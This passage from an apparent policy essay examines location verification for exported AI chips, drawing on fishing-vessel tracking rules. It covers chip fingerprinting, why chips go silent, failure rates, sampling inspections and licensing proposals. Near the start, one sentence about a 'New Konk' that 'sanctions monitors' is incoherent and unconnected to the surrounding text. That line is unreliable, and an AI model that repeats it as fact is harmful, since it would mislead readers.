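Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, with ten runs for each of two seeds. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to identify the chips from the other two. The closest match was the right chip 98.8% of the time, and 100% when they used the better of two runs.

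The result is promising, but the sample was very small. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels, or whether anyone could imitate them. Recording enough fingerprints would also take the manufacturer nearly 12 hours per chip, because a daily check over five years needs about 1,800 seeds, each with eight recorded runs of 2.9 seconds. Long runs also make it harder to measure distance in the same exchange. A 1% variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, would add 2,900 kilometres to the distance limit at fibre speed.

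The same idea worked against the New Konk, which sanctions monitors recognised by its shape and dimensions.

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't yet offer cryptographic proof for every chip. According to Nvidia, it can monitor the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but supports attestation only on the last two. An official who uses it to audit Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, therefore has to trust the operator's software more than with newer chips.

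### Nothing like radar

Radar can detect a ship on open water even when it has stopped broadcasting its position, but a chip is hidden inside a server in a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what outsiders can detect. Electricity use can reveal a large group of chips, and infrared cameras can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study gives the false-positive rate of this method.

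A building that looks hot in a thermal image is about as informative as a bright spot on a Sentinel-1 radar image. The heat shows that something large is there, but not which chips are inside or who exported them. A few hundred smuggled chips in an ordinary server room might not show up at all.

Neighbouring machines could provide some independent evidence. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes a technique in which systems regularly contact their neighbours and detect when one has been removed. The method can show that machines are still together but not where they are, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had moved the whole group.

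Radar can detect a ship that has stopped broadcasting its position, but inspectors have to check on a chip that has stopped responding. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections "don't really happen". If that remains true, officials can use a location check to learn that a chip has stopped responding, but they will have no independent way to find out why.

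### Who receives the reports

Chip location data would go to companies and the US government, not to the public, so the system would be closer to VMS than to AIS. As with VMS, going silent would be more suspicious because an operator couldn't claim to be hiding from rivals, though it may still fear the government that receives the reports. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list government surveillance and the loss of trade secrets among the risks to chip owners.

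Honest chip owners also have a better reason to report locations than most ships' crews do. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, location checks let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips and are obeying export controls.

However, access to the data would be reversed. At sea, the flag state often has the VMS track, while the coastal state, whose fish are at risk, doesn't. With chips, the US government would have the data, but the country where the chips are installed might not. Malaysian customs officers, for example, would then depend on Washington to tell them which chips had gone missing in Malaysia. Sharing reports of missing chips with the host country would help, as data sharing does when EU fishing vessels enter a neighbour's waters.

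### Chips that never report

A chip that nobody has enrolled in a location system leaves no gap in the tracking record, just like a vessel that has never carried AIS. Fleet Intelligence works only after the operator installs a program on each machine and enrols it.

Smugglers have little reason to do either. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that legally imported the chips. The chips then go to China under new labels, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. These chips would never have started replying, so a system that watched only for interrupted replies would miss all of them.

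Fisheries researchers found vessels missing from AIS data by comparing it with official registers, and officials could do the same with chips. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a complete list of serial numbers is much more realistic than a complete list of the world's fishing boats. The important step would be to set a deadline that runs from delivery, and to treat a chip as silent if it hasn't sent its first reply within, say, 60 days. Officials still couldn't follow the chip through a port or warehouse, but they would know when to seek an explanation. Nvidia's announced programme, as far as the company has described it, includes neither the deadline nor the comparison.

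### Why an honest chip goes silent

Most interruptions in a data centre have nothing to do with smuggling. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware faults, most often in the GPUs' memory, caused 78% of them.

When a training job is interrupted, its chips may still be able to answer a location check, because sometimes only the training program has crashed and restarting it fixes the problem. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could fix 73%.

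Other faults take longer to clear. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, but a restart could take up to 48 hours, including the wait for other jobs to finish. At the same availability, a fleet of 50,000 chips would average 250 out of service at any moment. Some of those would still reply, but a rule that treated each missed reply as suspicious would mostly flag machines waiting for a restart.

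A faulty chip may also leave its approved site for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. A chip on its way to repair sends no signal and is off-site, just as a diverted chip would be. Only the repair record or the chip's return would distinguish the two.

Owners also retire chips that still work. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, though it could physically run for much longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so a data centre with a limited power supply may earn more by replacing old ones. But Goedecke, a blogger who has collected evidence on how long AI chips last, cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company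 had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Retirement deserves particular attention because a retired chip may still be worth a lot to someone who can't buy a new one legally. The owner could sell a working chip and plausibly explain that it stopped reporting because it was retired.

Some chips never reply because their owners keep them on networks with no internet connection, often for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund proposes on-site audits for data centres with such networks. Officials know in advance that these chips won't reply, so the silence shouldn't raise an alarm. But it also gives them no information, so the audits have to replace the replies entirely.

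### Fifty thousand chips

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips abroad, and 5% of them fail or are retired each year. About 2,500 chips go silent for good. If someone diverts another 500, the company has 3,000 silent chips and a loss rate of 6% instead of 5%. Unless somebody has to return the dead chips or show them to an inspector, the diverted 500 could pass as dead chips.

Counting lost chips isn't enough to detect an extra 500 in a year, because 500 chips are only 1% of the fleet and nobody has published the normal loss rate of current AI chips to within one percentage point. If the rate were known to be 5% and chips failed independently, chance alone would rarely move the yearly total more than 100 above or below 2,500, so an extra 500 would be obvious.

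The only yearly replacement figure that is easy to find comes from a small, older system. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running 128 V100 GPUs, a 2017 model, for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or similar fix and eight needed new parts, from which the paper calculates an annual device failure rate of about 6.25%. But five of those parts were CPUs and two were network cards. Only one GPU failed, or 0.8% of the total, and one failure among 128 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. Goedecke mentions an online comment about an academic cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or less than 4% a year. None of these figures includes GPUs retired in bulk when a new model arrives.

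The 5% in the example is therefore an assumption, and a company that reported 6% couldn't be accused of anything on that basis.

Inspecting dead chips solves much of this problem. An owner can produce a broken chip years later, whereas a gap in a ship's track leaves nothing to examine. Suppose an inspector chooses *n* of the 3,000 silent chips at random and asks to see them. Since one in six is missing, the chance that all the chosen chips are there is about (5/6)^*n*. With 17 chips, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 chips had been diverted, the inspector would need to ask for about 150 to have the same chance.

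The inspector has to choose the chips, because an owner could easily produce 17 broken ones from a pile of 2,500. Dead chips are also hard to identify, because they can't sign a challenge or produce a fingerprint. Serial numbers help, but a forger might copy them. Returning dead chips to the manufacturer would be safer, because its engineers could examine them properly and it could refuse to supply a replacement until the old chip arrived.

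### When many chips go silent together

If 5% of chips fail permanently each year, a given chip has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of failing on any given day. If 64 chips in one rack stop replying on the same day, it is practically impossible that they all broke down separately. Something must have affected all of them, but it could be a broken network switch or a lorry that took the rack away.

Switch faults are common enough to matter. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect racks to the network had critical errors or crashed each month. If each switch served 64 chips, a fleet of 50,000 chips would need about 780 switches and have around five such failures a year. Each failure could cut off 64 chips at once, even if their operator is honest. Alibaba avoids most of these outages by connecting machines to two switches, but not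 every operator does.

Whole sites fail too. Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages at Delta in 855 days, or about one every 15 weeks. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. None came from a GPU fault. If every chip at such a site goes silent, an analyst should therefore suspect the site's connection first, just as an AIS analyst suspects the shore station when all the ships near it disappear together.

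The number of silent chips, their location and the length of the silence narrow the possible causes.

| Cause | Chips affected | Likely length of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or reset | One chip or server | Up to about two days |
| Broken chip | Usually one | Permanent, or until repair |
| Failed switch | All those connected to it | Until someone restarts or replaces it |
| Network or power outage | A whole site | Until service returns |
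| Retirement | Often a batch of one model | Permanent |
| Diversion | From a few to thousands | Permanent, or until a chip replies from elsewhere |

A long silence rules out most innocent causes, because owners have a financial reason to fix faults quickly. A switch left broken for a month, for example, would cost its owner a month's income from 64 chips. Permanent failure and retirement are exceptions. Both can look exactly like diversion, so the analyst needs documents or an inspection to tell the difference.

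After a power outage, the most useful figure is the number of chips that stay silent. If 10,000 go silent and 9,900 return two days later, the outage explains why those 9,900 went silent, but perhaps not the other 100. Some of the 100 may have been damaged when the power failed, and an inspector could check for that.

Repeated silence is weaker evidence of wrongdoing for a chip than for a ship. The Oyang 77's nine silences counted against its crew because a ship can fish illegally and reappear within days. A chip that keeps reappearing in the same building has probably never left. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months and another that did so twice in about a month. It recommends treating repeated losses as a sign of faulty hardware and considering whether to replace the machine.

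### A rule for silent chips

VMS works because its rules set out in advance what happens when reports stop. Published proposals for chips contain only parts of such a rule. Avellar's plan, for instance, provides for an inspection after a suspicious result. The Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a duty to explain missing reports, but its wording has become weaker. In the March 2026 text quoted by Rehman, the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks, whereas in the June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) it only "may include" one.

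An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee's website would instead have required licensed exporters to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had reached the wrong user or that someone had tampered with it. Silence alone might not have counted, so an exporter that asked no questions could have had nothing to report.

The table adapts the VMS procedure to chips. The right-hand column is an extrapolation from fishing rules, not a published proposal, and nobody has tested it.

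| Step | Fishing vessels | Possible rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A report at least every two hours in most EU waters | A reply once a day |
| Grace period | 12 hours without data | Seven days |
| Duty to explain | WCPFC members record the reason for a silence | The owner gives the cause, with any repair record, within another seven days |
| Substitute report | The master sends positions by other means every four hours | Live video of the chip and its serial number |
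| Inspection | The vessel stays in port until the device works | The owner returns the chip or shows it to an inspector |

A daily interval is realistic because Fleet Intelligence already checks the integrity of enrolled machines daily. The grace period should be long enough for ordinary repairs. At the interruption rate in the 32,000-GPU job, a fleet of 50,000 chips with eight in each server would have about 100 server interruptions a week, affecting about 800 chips. Most of these chips should be back within seven days, since Delta's restarts took no more than 48 hours. If 5% of chips were lost each year, about 48 a week would stop reporting permanently.

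A week would be far too long for a fishing boat, which could enter a closed area and leave again in that time. A week matters less for a chip, because a smuggler's customer wants to use it for years. But a chip can reach almost any country in a week, so the rule would do more to expose diversion than to intercept it.

Fleet Intelligence's telemetry could shorten some inquiries. It covers temperature, memory errors and connection faults, so a chip's last reports before it goes silent may show that it was already failing. Like a VMS unit's fault report, these signs support the owner's explanation but don't prove it, because the owner could have repaired the chip and sold it.

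The analogy is weakest when the owner doesn't cooperate. A fishing boat has to return to port, where officials can hold it, but a chip doesn't have to return anywhere. The supplier could instead withhold new chips, spare parts and technical support. Officials could also borrow a rule from the north-eastern US fisheries, where time when a boat's tracker is silent counts as time spent fishing. Similarly, a missing chip would count towards a company's licensed total until the company accounted for it. If a company licensed for 50,000 chips diverted 500, it could have only 49,500 others, and it could not replace the missing ones by claiming they were broken.

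These penalties would work on a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, but they would have little effect on a shell company that made one purchase and disappeared. The missed deadline after delivery would at least alert officials while the trail was fairly recent.

### Cost, false alarms and secrecy

Timing itself is cheap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that it was the least expensive of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Manufacturers can cite higher costs elsewhere. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that a 2020 analysis found that secure location tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, mainly because it required special production rooms. An extra $3 would ruin the market for such a cheap part,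 but it hardly matters for a chip that can bring in $36,000 in a year. Inspections would be the main expense, and random sampling would keep their number down.

False alarms are a stronger objection. Even with a week's grace, the company in the example would have to explain about 48 silent chips a week, almost all of which had simply broken or been retired. Data centres already keep repair records, so most explanations should take little extra work. Officials could also accept one explanation for a whole rack or outage. But the rule would burden a small company without good records more than a large one, and officials should not treat poor records as evidence of smuggling.

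Critics also worry about secrecy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the security mechanism could learn the locations of chips in sensitive government and military systems. Supporters writing in the Washington Examiner reply that a timed check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. But someone still has to store the results, and attackers would want to steal a list of chip locations. Sensitive sites could stay off the network and accept inspections instead. When officials don't need to know which building a chip is in, they could record only that it is in an approved country.

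### The pressure to send false replies

If inspectors visit when a chip stops replying, anyone who diverts a chip has a reason to make it appear to still be replying from its approved site. People evading ship tracking have similarly faked vessels' tracks, though a chip's replies are harder to fake than AIS messages.

As with ships, inspectors therefore need to check some chips that seem to be in order, which takes more work than checking silent ones. If 500 of 47,500 replying chips were sending false replies, an inspector would have to examine about 280 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. If the same 500 had gone silent instead, examining 17 silent chips would give the same chance. The visits should also be unannounced.

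A system like this could be useful even if some cheats escaped it. Ansari argues that hardware checks should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the safeguards the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material. Interference can be possible as long as it is likely to leave signs an inspector can find.

Some lawmakers want to disable chips that go silent rather than work out why they did. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, Infobae reports. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar idea called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A diverted chip could then stop working when its licence expired, even if nobody had found it. An honest owner's chips could stop working too, and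 region locking raises the same worry. A licence that wrongly expires could shut down the owner's computers, whereas the owner of a chip wrongly flagged by a location check would have to explain or accept an inspection.
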